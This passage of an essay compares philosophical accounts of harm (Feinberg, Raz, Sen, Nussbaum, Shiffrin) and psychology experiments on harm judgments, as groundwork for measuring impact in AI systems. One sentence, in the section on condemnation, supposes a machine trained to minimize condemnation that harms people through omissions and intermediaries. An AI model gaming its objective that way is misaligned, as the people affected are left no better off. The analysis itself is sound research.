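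Turner's division of impact into two parts largely matches Feinberg's distinction between ulterior and welfare interests. Ruining the pebbles sets back an ulterior interest of the pebble-hoarders, while the asteroid destroys the welfare interests of everyone it hits. Feinberg treats welfare interests separately because they don't depend on wants in the same way. People have a stake in their ultimate goals because they want to achieve them, and they lose that stake if they stop wanting to. But health is good for people even if they don't want it.

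Feinberg is also stricter than Turner about which wants count. A football fan with no money on the match may desperately want the team to win, but has no stake in the result and isn't harmed if it loses. A sudden desire to go to the cinema doesn't create an interest either. To create one, a want must be stable and deep-rooted, and the person must have a reasonable hope of fulfilling it and some influence over whether that happens. This stricter standard helps with the worry that Turner's claim is true by definition, because researchers can identify settled aims in advance.

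A settled aim can also concern somebody else. Feinberg thinks that anyone who maims a child also harms a loving parent, apart from the money and time the parent then spends on care. By the same reasoning, the woman whose brother falls gravely ill is herself harmed. But a passer-by who sees a driver knock down a stranger may be very upset and still have nearly all of their own interests intact. The same goes for a listener who learns of torture on Turner's distant planet. So on Feinberg's account, news can matter a great deal to people without harming them.

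### Valuable options and independence

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, tied harm to autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Autonomous people, roughly, direct their own lives, which requires an adequate range of valuable options and freedom from somebody else's command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Raz's view that "depriving a person of opportunities or of the ability to use them" harms that person. Raz adds that one can also harm people by frustrating the projects and relationships they have already taken up. His account therefore counts both lost options and frustrated goals as harms. Imprisonment is harmful in both ways, since it rules out many things prisoners had never thought of doing and separates them from their families.

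Other punishments take away much less. The encyclopedia's example is the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who started a match in England's top division while wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for a drink-driving offence. People watching him play would hardly have said that he lacked valuable options. Similarly, if a state replaced a heavy tobacco tax with a fine for smoking, and smokers paid less in fines than they had in tax, the change would be an improvement in terms of what smokers can afford to do.

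Raz answers that coercion violates independence even when it removes few options. Because coercion usually reduces people's options, people have come to treat it by convention as a sign of contempt, even when its practical effects are negligible. In the extreme case, a willing slave who would choose to do everything the master orders may have excellent options but is still not autonomous. Meir Dan-Cohen, a legal theorist, uses a similar example to argue that slavery is evil because it insults dignity, which is separate from both autonomy and welfare.

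This complicates the case of the man in the locked room. People who judge that he was harmed may be objecting to the jailer's power over him rather than to the lost option. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some people that the jailer locked the door and others that the lock jammed by accident, since the man loses the same option either way.

Raz also thought that people can suffer harm without losing anything they had. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes him as saying that a government has a duty to provide an adequate range of valuable options and harms people if it fails to. This duty sets the baseline for harm, as the default does in the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

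### Capability and functioning

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, asked how to judge how well off people are, not how to define harm. His answer was to look at their capability, which is their power to achieve functionings, rather than at the functionings themselves. Functionings are the things people actually do and are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* quotes his examples, which range from being adequately nourished to having self-respect and taking part in the life of the community.

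Two people may be equally undernourished, one because he is fasting and the other because he has no food. The man who is fasting could eat but has chosen not to. Suppose a thief empties his kitchen without his knowledge. He eats no less than he would have anyway, but he can no longer refuse food. If he was fasting as a protest, this may matter to him a good deal, because refusing food he doesn't have is a weak protest. Some goals include having an alternative, so a goal-based measure sometimes has to count options that the person doesn't intend to take.

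Sen formally defines a capability as a set of "vectors of functionings", where each vector is a complete package of things a person could do and be together. This is more exact than a list of options. A family that can afford school fees or medicine, but not both, has two packages available. A list of separate options would show schooling and medicine for this family and also for a richer family that can have both.

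Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who helped to develop the approach, listed ten in *Women and Human Development* (2000): life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that a decent society must bring everyone up to a threshold level of each capability and then leave them free to decide whether to use it. On her view, someone who works all the time has not lost the capability for play if they could stop and play.

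### Conflict with a person's will

These accounts usually compare what people have with what they had before, would otherwise have had or ought to have. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, argues against defining harm by comparison. She starts from the idea that harms seem to matter more than benefits of equal or even greater size. If a surgeon can't ask a patient, it may be right to injure the patient to prevent a worse injury, but it is wrong to injure a healthy patient to provide a benefit, even a large one. The healthy patient could reasonably ask for compensation even after coming to appreciate the benefit, while the patient saved from a worse injury could not. This difference would be hard to explain if harms and benefits were only steps down and up the same scale.

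Shiffrin proposes that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it seriously conflicts with their will or leaves a severe gulf between their will and the condition. Death is the extreme case, because it makes exercising one's will impossible. Whether a condition is foreign can depend on the person's surroundings. Deafness is often a harm in a community where most people hear and speak, but Shiffrin thinks it may not have been one on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where hearing people also widely used sign language.

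Unlike a simple preference theory, this account doesn't count every disappointment as a harm. Many preferences can go unfulfilled without making a person's life feel alien to them, and people who enter a contest have accepted that they may lose. Shiffrin also holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars isn't harmed. Rabenberg finds this strange and thinks the billionaire is harmed, though not severely.

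Shiffrin's account does well with a case that causes trouble for comparative accounts of harm. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, takes the case from Feinberg. Kidnappers seize a model and keep her out of the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before, so the harm appears only when one compares her situation with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who counts opportunities among a person's possessions could disagree, since by the evening she had lost the chance to enter the pageant that she had in the morning. But in another version, a rival gang would have abducted her if the first had not. She would then have missed the pageant anyway, and it is doubtful that she had any real opportunity that morning. Feinberg still found it obvious that the first gang harmed her. Shiffrin's account can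 explain why, because being held captive is foreign to her will whatever the rival gang was planning.

### Which measure each account supports

The runner's knee injury and the closing of the painting studio make the differences easier to see.

| Account | Knee injury | Studio closes | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Harm: sets back her main aim and her health | No harm unless she has a settled aim that involves painting | Goal-based for long-range aims, close to option-based for welfare interests |
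| Raz | Harm: frustrates a project and removes valuable options | A lost option, minor if her range is still adequate | Mainly option-based, counting only valuable options |
| Sen | Large loss of capability | Small loss of capability | Option-based, weighted by value |
| Nussbaum | Loss of bodily health, serious if it takes her below the threshold | No serious loss while she has other ways to create and play | Option-based, with a short list of options |
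| Shiffrin | Harm if it leaves her with a life foreign to her will | No harm | Closer to goal-based, but without a scale |

The simple option-based measure gave every conceivable pursuit the same weight, which none of these writers would do. However, a formal argument supports equal weights, and its assumptions seem reasonable.

### Why counting options seems natural, and where it fails

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), two economists, asked how to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They assumed three rules, or axioms:

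- **No-choice situations are equal.** Someone who can only run and someone who can only play chess have the same freedom of choice, because neither has a choice.
- **Some choice is better than none.** Being able to run or paint offers more freedom than being able only to run.
- **Independence.** If one adds the same new option to two sets, the set that offered more freedom before still offers more, and two sets that were equal remain equal.

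The axioms imply that {running, painting} and {singing, chess} rank equally. By the first axiom, {running} and {singing} rank equally, so adding painting to both shows that {running, painting} ranks equally with {singing, painting}. The first axiom also ranks {painting} and {chess} equally, so adding singing to both shows that {singing, painting} ranks equally with {singing, chess}. Larger sets always rank above smaller ones. For example, the second axiom ranks {running, painting} above {running}, and adding singing to both ranks a set of three above a set of two. Repeating these steps for sets of any size shows that the only possible ranking is by number of options, a ranking Pattanaik and Xu call naive.

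The option-based measure in the runner's example reduces to this ranking if one rates each pursuit as simply possible or impossible.

Independence can lead to results that seem wrong. By the first axiom, being able only to run and being able only to play chess on Mondays offer equal freedom. By independence, they remain equal if chess on Tuesdays is added to both, and the count is two in each case. But someone who can run or play chess seems to have more freedom than someone who can only choose which evening to play chess. A measure could also give credit for variety, but the most varied set isn't always the largest, so the two standards can conflict. The count also depends on how the options are described. Chess is one option, or seven if each day of the week counts separately. Amodei and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to measure change in a room with a spinning fan.

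Sen objected that a choice among three terrible jobs gives a person less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones. He also rejected the first axiom, because he thought someone whose only option is the life she would have chosen anyway is freer than someone whose only option is a life she would hate. He concluded that one can't judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering how good the options are.

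The simplest way to account for the value of options is to rate a set of them by the one the person most prefers. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* surveys this approach alongside counting, and considers how to combine them. Suppose the runner values running at 10, painting at 3, singing at 2 and chess at 1.

| Options open to her | Number of options | Value of the best one |
|---|---|---|
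| Running | 1 | 10 |
| Running, painting | 2 | 10 |
| Painting, singing, chess | 3 | 3 |

Counting options ranks the last set highest, although it leaves out running, the only thing she cares about. Comparing only the best option in each set, which is in effect the goal-based measure, ranks the first two sets equally, so losing painting does not make her worse off. One way to combine the standards is to compare the best options first and use the number of options to break ties. This ranks running and painting first, running alone second and the set without running last, which seems about right.

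People also don't know exactly what they will want later, and economists call the resulting wish to keep options open a preference for flexibility. This uncertainty leads to weights between the two extremes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the woman will go on caring only about running and a 10% chance that she will switch to painting. Each event lowered one rating by 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the knee injury and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from the studio's closing. If she were certain never to paint, the expected loss from the studio's closing would be zero. Sen would still count it as a loss, since he thought that freedom can matter for its own sake as well as for what it leads to. Experiments can test whether ordinary people agree with him.

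### Worthless options and dangerous ones

Losing an opportunity to be swindled is nothing to regret. Raz handles such cases by counting only valuable options, and he thought governments may even have a duty to eliminate repugnant ones. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong the claim that bad options make no difference to the value of autonomy. One reason to doubt that claim is that a treasurer who never had access to the money never had the chance to choose honesty. Still, it seems right that a worthless option should usually count for little.

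The harder question is who decides which options are worthless. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* discusses Robert Nozick's idea that an objective ranking of values leaves gaps, and that people express their individuality in the pattern they choose within those gaps. If so, an outsider who applies the same weights to everyone's options will undervalue some of the lives that people have reason to want. Weighting options by each person's own preferences avoids this, but makes the measure largely goal-based. An option-based measure can exclude worthless options only if someone specifies, at least roughly, which options are good for people in general. Nussbaum did this, and some designers of AI metrics have also modelled their measures on capabilities.

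An extra option can also leave people worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares removing some options to a tree surgeon cutting off a branch so that the rest of the tree can flourish. Its example is serious gambling, through which people may lose the jobs and families they care about most. The entry also suggests that a ban would probably do more damage in practice. The natural reply is to measure options over a longer period, since a casino at first gives people something to do in the evenings but may lead a gambler to lose a house and a marriage over ten years.

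This reply works only if one predicts what people will actually do. Attainable utility assumes a perfect agent, which would walk past the casino, so opening one could never lower attainable utility if everything else stayed the same. The measure would therefore miss the harm to an actual gambler. It does better when an option changes how other people behave. A shop assistant who can open the safe is a more attractive target for robbers than one who can't, so even a perfect agent would be worse off knowing the combination.

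### Pain

Raz's account implies that pain is not in itself a harm, which Shiffrin calls awkward. Raz and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson both deny that pain is a form of harm, though Raz accepts that it gives people moral reasons much like those that harm gives. Shiffrin is sympathetic to Raz's idea that harm impedes autonomy, but thinks it tends to leave out noxious, intrusive conditions that are temporary.

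Lost options can't fully explain why severe pain is harmful. Defenders of an option-based account can point out that such pain is disabling. People in agony can't read, work or hold a conversation, and chronic pain can take over a life. But suppose two patients must lie completely still for an hour while a surgeon operates on their feet. One has a local anaesthetic and the other doesn't, and both recover fully. Neither can do anything that takes movement. The one without the anaesthetic may also be unable to follow the radio, but missing a programme doesn't explain why that hour is so much worse.

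A better reply is to put freedom from pain on the list. Feinberg counted the absence of severe pain as a welfare interest, and Nussbaum's entry on the senses includes being able to avoid pain that serves no purpose. The patient without the anaesthetic then lacks an important capability. However, a mild ache and agony both remove the option of being free from pain, so the size of the loss has to depend on how much the operation hurts. The option-based measure therefore gives the right answer here only if it includes a judgment about how experiences feel.

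Shiffrin explains the harm of pain by the way it forces something alien and unwanted into a person's awareness. This seems more natural than an explanation based on lost options or frustrated goals, because it directly describes the experience. An engineer could accept it and add a separate penalty for pain, rather than trying to explain all harm as lost options.

### People and animals without plans

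Rabenberg doubts that mice have wills but is sure that one can harm them. This is a problem for any account that defines harm by a clash with the will. Shiffrin responds that people speak of harming plants and insects in an extended sense, meaning damage to the way they function, and that her subject is the harm that matters most in moral theory. Rabenberg replies that killing and mutilation are standard examples of harm, and that both can happen to a mouse as well as to a person.

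Rabenberg's other examples involve people. Bob is so severely depressed that he has no wishes, and someone breaks his arm. The injury plainly harms him, even though it can't conflict with his will and doesn't set back any goal he has. In the other example, a child may strongly want to keep playing in the mud. A parent who calls the child in goes against that will but, in Rabenberg's view, does no harm.

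Option-based accounts handle Bob more easily. He can do less with a broken arm, whether or not he wants to do anything at the moment, and he may recover from his depression and want to use it. These accounts also explain why blinding a newborn is a serious harm. A newborn has no projects, so the loss would be close to nothing if measured by its present goals, but blindness removes an enormous range of things the child could later have done. Feinberg argued elsewhere that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. By contrast, a child called in from the mud loses a few minutes' play and no later options.

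One can assess what animals are able to do without assuming that they make plans. Nussbaum later extended her approach to animals, and counts it as a loss if an animal can't live in the way characteristic of its kind. A hen in a cage too small for it to spread its wings has lost an ability. This requires some view about which abilities matter to a hen, but researchers can investigate that by offering hens choices and seeing what they will work for.

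Rabenberg also imagines someone who breaks an unconscious person's arm and restores it before they wake up. He thinks the break is a harm and the restoration a benefit. The person seems to lose no options, because they can't use the arm while unconscious and they wake up with all their abilities. Perhaps the best reply is that breaking the arm wronged the person without harming them, although anyone who says this should probably say the same about the man in the locked room.

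The harm of pain is hardest to explain as a loss of options when the victim has little future. A newborn who will live for only a few days has no plans and almost no later options to lose, yet a painful and useless procedure would harm the child greatly, simply because it hurts.

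## Experiments on how people judge harm done to others

Most people who hear about the newborn will probably agree that the procedure harms the child, but philosophers tend to choose their own cases and consult their own reactions. Psychologists have put related questions to thousands of adults and shown simple dramas to infants. Most of these psychologists wanted to know what makes an act morally wrong, and they seldom asked how much the victim had lost. Their results still bear on Turner's claim, because the facts about a victim that affect people's judgments are a clue to what those people count as a loss. People who think of harm as suffering should care whether the victim can feel. Those who think of it as a setback to goals should care what the victim was trying to do, and those who think of it as lost options should care what the victim could have done, whether or not the victim wanted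 to do it.

### Whom people would least like to harm

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a robot and God. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared the characters in all 78 possible pairs, judging, for example, whether the girl is more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee.

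The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called Experience and Agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, desire and joy, and it accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency includes self-control, planning, memory and thought, and it accounted for 8%. Respondents thought that God has a great deal of Agency but little Experience.

The researchers also asked people which of two characters it would be more painful for them to harm if they were forced to harm one. Across the characters, the answers correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. Squaring these correlations shows that Experience accounts for about 72% of the variation in reluctance to harm and Agency for about 7%. Judgments about who deserves punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with Agency (0.82) than with Experience (0.22).

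This result is some evidence against the idea that people think of harm mainly as wrecking somebody's plans. Planning belongs to Agency, and respondents were not most reluctant to harm the best planners. But desire belongs to Experience, and a character who seems able to feel pain also seems able to want things, so the survey can't show whether respondents were protecting the character's feelings or its wants. The question also concerns the respondent's own discomfort, which may not match the size of the victim's loss. For example, most people would find it more painful to slap a child than to ruin a stranger's pension, even though the stranger would lose more.

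The wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both Experience and Agency, but so did liking a character and wanting to make it happy. The pattern may therefore only mean that people value adult human minds highly. It is not clear evidence that people look beyond feelings when destruction would take away a character's whole future.

### Harm as a template for wrongdoing

Kurt Gray, who co-wrote the survey, later developed a general theory of moral judgment from this division. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of an agent who intends something and a patient, the one acted on, who suffers. They summed up the key elements as intention and pain. Schein and Gray (2018) revised the idea in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, where "dyadic" refers to the pair of minds, and conceded that the earlier claims had gone further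 than the evidence. In the revised theory, harm means an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, and the more clearly an act fits this description, the more immoral it seems.

The paper opens with a sentence containing an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." The girl's crying is enough for readers to judge at once that the man did something immoral, even though they don't know what gishing is. The sentence doesn't mention what she was trying to do or what she can no longer do.

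Schein and Gray also report that when they asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harm such as murder or abuse. This is good evidence that people think of harm first when they think about wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence about what harm is, since murder and abuse count as harms on almost any account.

The theory's wording changed from "pain" in 2012 to "damage" in 2018. Schein and Gray allow the damage to be physical destruction, mental suffering or even spiritual defilement, depending on what the observer believes. This lets them explain moral judgments across many cultures, but it also means that the theory no longer favors suffering over other kinds of loss. A closed studio or a locked door could count as damage too. The theory is still linked to feeling, because a patient has to seem vulnerable, and the patients people see as vulnerable are those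 who seem able to feel.

Schein and Gray illustrate that link with two turkey farmers interviewed by the writer Jonathan Safran Foer. One keeps birds in tiny cages with their beaks and claws seared off, and sees no harm in it. The other hates the idea of harming his birds. Both farmers know what a caged turkey can't do. Schein and Gray think they disagree about whether the bird has a rich mental life, and that people who depend on factory farming have a motive to deny it. An option-based measure would count the turkey's loss of movement the same way whatever anyone thought about its mind. If Schein and Gray are right, many observers would ignore that loss until they were convinced that it bothered the bird.

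People also disagree about which humans are vulnerable. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Kurt Gray report that liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. When the researchers changed these assumptions experimentally, moral evaluations changed too. So two observers may judge the same loss differently because of who suffered it. Anyone checking a measure of harm against human judgments therefore has to decide whose judgments to use, and about which victims.

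Critics of the dyadic theory point to acts that people call wrong although nobody seems to get hurt, such as consensual incest. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others took these cases to show that people condemn first and think up a victim afterwards. Schein and Gray answer that researchers had assumed the acts were harmless, and that participants see plenty of harm in them, especially when they have to answer quickly. That may well be true, but if people perceive some harm in everything they condemn, the theory risks being true by definition, like Turner's claim. The evidence for the theory is stronger where researchers measure perceived harm and perceived wrongness separately and could have found that they diverge.

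### Victims who can't feel or find out

In four experiments reported in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Ward, Olsen and Wegner found that participants attributed more mind to an unconscious victim when they read that someone had deliberately harmed the victim. The victims were a patient in a vegetative state, a robot and a corpse. If people think that a victim must be able to feel, they ought to conclude that a corpse can't be harmed, but many adjusted their view of the corpse instead. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes one story in which a nurse intentionally unplugs the patient's food supply. Participants who read it credited the patient with more mind than those who read that the nurse did the job properly.

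Ward's explanation is that people sense that something wrong is happening and infer that someone must be there to receive the wrong. This fits the idea that people expect a victim to have experiences. But the effect wasn't specific to suffering, because participants also credited the victims with more self-control and more ability to plan for the future. A fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants who read that a boss physically abused an employee called Sharon thought she had less mind and was less able to feel pain than did participants who read that the boss behaved normally. The researchers connect this with dehumanization, in which people play down the humanity of those whom others mistreat. An observer's estimate of how much Sharon can suffer is therefore not a reliable measure of how badly the boss has hurt her.

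Later work suggests that the effect on unconscious victims is real but small. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) repeated the robot experiment with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about a robot called George, whose caretaker regularly either oils its circuits or stabs its sensors with a scalpel. Half read that George can detect and show emotions, and half read that it can't. They then rated how much they agreed that George can feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

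| | Stabbed | Oiled |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First experiment, George shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second experiment, George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment, George shows no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Stabbing raised the rating in every row, but by no more than about half a point, and every average is well below the midpoint of 4. Most people still disagreed that the robot could feel pain, though a little less firmly when someone had stabbed it. Wieringa and colleagues also found no overall effect of stabbing on how much mind people attributed to George. Participants who saw more capacity for pain also saw more mind in general, but once the researchers adjusted for perceived capacity for pain, stabbing lowered the attribution of mind. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

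The same participants judged the stabbing to be wrong. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated it 2.33 on average in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, against about 5.15 for the oiling in both. Whether George could show emotions made no detectable difference to these ratings, though it clearly affected how much pain people thought George could feel. So people can firmly condemn an attack while doubting that the victim feels anything. They may have been responding to George's lost abilities, since a scalpel in the sensors presumably damages what a robot can do, but they may instead have been reacting to the caretaker's cruelty. They also rated him as much less kind and helpful in general than the caretaker who oiled the robot.

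These experiments bear indirectly on Nagel's betrayed man, who never learns that his friends ridicule him. Like a corpse, he is unaware of what is done to him, but he has a mind, so people don't have to imagine one to see him as a victim. If people say that the betrayal harms him, they may agree with Nagel that it is bad in itself, or they may be imagining how he would feel if he found out. By Schein and Gray's account, people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because they think about what could have happened. An observer might similarly imagine the man in the locked room getting up and trying the door.

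Beliefs about an afterlife create a similar ambiguity. Schein and Gray mention a belief among Brahmans in India that it is highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believe the son is supposed to purify his father through a vegetarian diet, and that breaking it condemns his father's soul to eternal suffering. The judgment is therefore partly about the father's feelings, but a visitor who thinks the dead feel nothing might take it as proof that people care about more than feelings. Before researchers can use a judgment about an unaware victim as evidence against a theory of harm, they have to ask participants what they think the victim will experience.

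### Helpers and hinderers

Another line of research begins with a character who is trying to do something. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet that repeatedly tried and failed to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a second puppet pushed the climber up the hill, and in others a third puppet pushed it down. Given a choice between these two puppets, both age groups tended to reach for the one that had helped.

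If this is right, people may care about blocked goals before they can speak. But critics objected that superficial features of the helping scenes might have attracted the infants, and several large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a method before collecting data, have since failed to find that infants prefer helpers. One is the multi-laboratory study that Lucca and colleagues published in 2025. A general preference for helpers among infants now looks doubtful.

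Infants could still tell helping from hindering without preferring either character. Pepe, Woo and colleagues tested this with 104 infants aged 14 and 15 months in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior* (2025). The infants watched animations in which a yellow ball tried to push a boulder up a hill. One character helped it to the top and another pushed it back to the bottom. In a new scene, the ball was trying to jump onto a platform but a wall stood in its way, and each of the other two characters was shown moving the wall aside for it.

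Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 52 infants in this version looked longer when the former hinderer moved the wall than when the former helper did, as though they had expected the hinderer to remain unhelpful. Another 52 infants saw the same two characters move the wall for a stranger, and their looking times didn't differ. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants mainly infer how two individuals relate to each other, not whether someone is helpful in general. Across both groups, the infants looked for an average of 20.1 seconds when the former hinderer helped and 18.4 seconds when the former helper did, a modest difference.

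So by 14 or 15 months, infants probably register whether one character is advancing or blocking another's goal. This is some support for the goal-based side of Turner's claim. But the animations don't separate a blocked goal from an unpleasant feeling. The ball grunts as though disappointed when it fails, and it jumps and cheers when it reaches the platform, so an infant who ignored goals and attended only to whether the ball seemed happy might show the same pattern. The animations also don't separate blocking a goal from removing an option, because the hinderer only stops the ball from doing what it is trying to do. Schein and Gray cite infant research of this kind as evidence that harm is a basis for judging others from an early age.

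### Working out what someone is trying to do

Adults easily recognize helping and hindering, and computer models offer a possible explanation of how. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues suggested that observers reason backwards from actions to goals. The observer assumes that each character acts more or less sensibly, given the obstacles it faces and its beliefs about the others, and infers the goal that best explains its actions. This is called inverse planning because it reverses planning, which goes from a goal to actions.

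Suppose a blue character goes out of its way to push a box off a red character's path. Before seeing this, an observer thinks Blue is equally likely to be helping Red, hindering Red or ignoring Red. Let the chance of such a push be 0.6 if Blue is helping, 0.05 if it is hindering and 0.1 if it is ignoring Red. The probability that Blue is helping is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.8. This inference depends on where Red is going. If Red were walking in the opposite direction, a helper would have no reason to move the box, and the observer would learn very little from the push about Blue's attitude to Red.

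Ullman and colleagues found that a model of this kind matched people's judgments better than a simpler one based on perceptual cues. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which 200 adults judged the characters' goals and relationships in 100 animations, with 20 people rating each one. The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and found that the halves' average answers had a correlation of 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships. The participants were right about 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. The researchers' model, SIMPLE, came closer to the human answers than the other models they tried.

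These high levels of agreement suggest that observers find it natural to keep track of what other people want, which a purely option-based observer wouldn't need to do. Moving the box enlarges the area Red can reach whichever way Red is walking, so the push benefits Red in either case on an option-based measure, but only if the box was in the way on a goal-based one. People who describe the push as help in one case and as pointless in the other are using Red's goal. They might still see harm in a wall around a place Red never visits, because recognizing help is a different task from judging how much someone has lost.

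One version of the task comes closer to measuring a loss. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), which used it to test AI systems, reports human answers that Wu and colleagues had collected about 24 pictures of two agents in a grid. Fifty people rated how far the blue agent was trying to help or hinder the red one. In the other condition, 50 ratings concerned whether the red agent would have reached a star if the blue agent had not been there. This second question applies the counterfactual account of harm to a simple case. It helps to ask it separately from the question about intention, because someone can try hard to help and make no difference, or get in the way by accident. However, success here means only reaching the star, so the question can't show whether observers mind when the red agent loses access to the rest of the grid.

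### Harms that nobody calls wrong

Many of these studies use judgments of wrongness to measure harm, which is a problem because people often hurt each other without doing anything wrong. Royzman and Borislow (2022) called such cases wrongless harms. In one of their stories, a boxer hits an opponent to win a competition. In another, a woman breaks up with her boyfriend to have more time for her career. Participants agreed that the boxer and the woman had put their own interests first but denied that either had acted immorally. Royzman and Borislow tested the conditions that various theories had proposed for turning a harm into a wrong, and for each condition they found harmful acts that met it without seeming immoral. They concluded that moral judgment is too capricious to fit any template.

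Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, replied that these tests had left out an important factor, whether people thought the act unjust. Paulo Sousa, Jared Piazza and others had developed the view that people condemn a harmful act when they think it unjust, and not simply because it hurts. Kürthy and Sousa took six of the stories and had 301 Americans read two each, then asked whether the act was unjust or unfair and whether it was morally wrong. Most participants answered yes to both questions or no to both. The correlation between the answers ranged from 0.42 for the break-up to 0.85 for the boxing match, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match.

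A correlation doesn't show that injustice causes the condemnation, so they wrote a fair and an unfair version of four stories and gave 888 new participants one version each. The last column below shows how strongly the version was related to whether people called the act morally wrong.

| Story | What happens in the unfair version | Correlation with "morally wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up | She leaves without explanation, though he was always considerate | 0.63 |
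| Chess | A dishonest expert tricks a naive beginner into playing | 0.81 |
| Lost jobs | A thriving firm drops two hard workers for a little extra profit | 0.29 |
| Boxing | The boxer lands an illegal punch | 0.84 |

Overall, 97% of participants agreed that the person responsible could foresee the harm, in fair and unfair versions alike. So foreseeable harm alone didn't determine whether participants condemned the act, and unfairness made a large difference. This convincingly answers Royzman and Borislow. It is less clear that Kürthy and Sousa held the amount of harm constant, because they asked whether the harm was foreseeable but not how great it was. An illegal punch may do more damage than a legal one, and losing a partner probably hurts more when they won't say why.

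The story about jobs is the cleanest comparison. In both versions the two employees enjoy their work, will be distressed by the news and will need some time to find similar jobs. The versions differ in how hard the employees have worked and how badly the firm needs the money. Condemnation still rose in the unfair version, but by much less than in the other three stories. One story is limited evidence, especially since the unfairness was also less obvious in this one. Its two versions differed less than those of the other stories in how many participants called the act unjust.

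Kürthy and Sousa treated the employees' distress as the harm, asking participants only whether the employer could foresee it. The employees were also losing an income, work they enjoyed and whatever they had hoped to do next, and those losses would come first in a goal-based or option-based account. Specifying the harm in advance was reasonable in a study of wrongness, but it means the results can't show whether ordinary people would have described the harm the same way.

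Schein and Gray can explain the boxer case, since they never held that harm is sufficient for condemnation. They think moral judgments also require a broken norm and negative feelings, and a legal punch in a boxing match breaks no norm. That seems fair, but it strengthens the case against using wrongness ratings to measure harm, because a high rating may reflect harm, a broken norm or negative feelings.

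### Why condemnation is a poor measure of loss

Schein and Gray's review contains several comparisons in which victims lose about as much but people condemn the acts differently. People think it worse to poison an opponent by recommending a salad with peanuts in it than to keep quiet while the opponent orders the salad. They blame a company for raising the price of a life-saving drug, but blame it less if it sells the drug to an intermediary who then raises the price, although patients pay in both cases. People also distinguish a killing from a fatal accident, although both victims lose everything. All these judgments make sense as judgments about the person responsible. But a machine trained to minimize condemnation might harm people through omissions and intermediaries instead of directly, and those people would be no better off.

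Asking people directly how harmful an act was helps, but perhaps only partly, because their ratings may also reflect how much they condemn the act. Schein and Gray argue that harmful acts seem immoral and that immoral acts then seem more harmful, as Hanna also suspected. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing losses that nobody is to blame for, such as those from an illness or a storm, or by asking how much compensation would put things right, as studies of mock jurors do.

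The evidence about brief pain has the same weakness. One widely used set of moral scenarios includes an adult who sticks a pin into a child's hand, and Schein and Gray report that liberals and conservatives alike consistently condemn such acts. The child recovers almost at once and can do everything as before, so people evidently object even when there is no lasting loss of options. But nobody condemns a nurse for giving the child an injection, so people are partly objecting to the adult's motive. The scenario shows that pointless pain can be enough for condemnation, but it doesn't show how people would weigh an hour of pain against a small but permanent loss of ability.

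### A test that would separate suffering from lost options

None of these experiments varies the victim's suffering and the victim's options independently, so the results for the girl who cries, the patient who loses a food supply and the ball at the bottom of the hill each have more than one possible explanation. A simple experiment could vary the two separately. Participants would read about a woman who has an hour-long throat operation. The versions would differ in whether the anaesthetic works or fails through a fault nobody could have foreseen, and in whether she recovers completely or can never sing again, though she can speak as well as before. The story would make clear that she has never wanted to sing. Each participant would read one version and rate how much worse off the operation left her than a painless one with a complete recovery would have.

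| | Harm if judged by feelings | Harm if judged by her goals | Harm if judged by her options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful, full recovery | Large | Depends on whether avoiding pain was already a goal | Slight |
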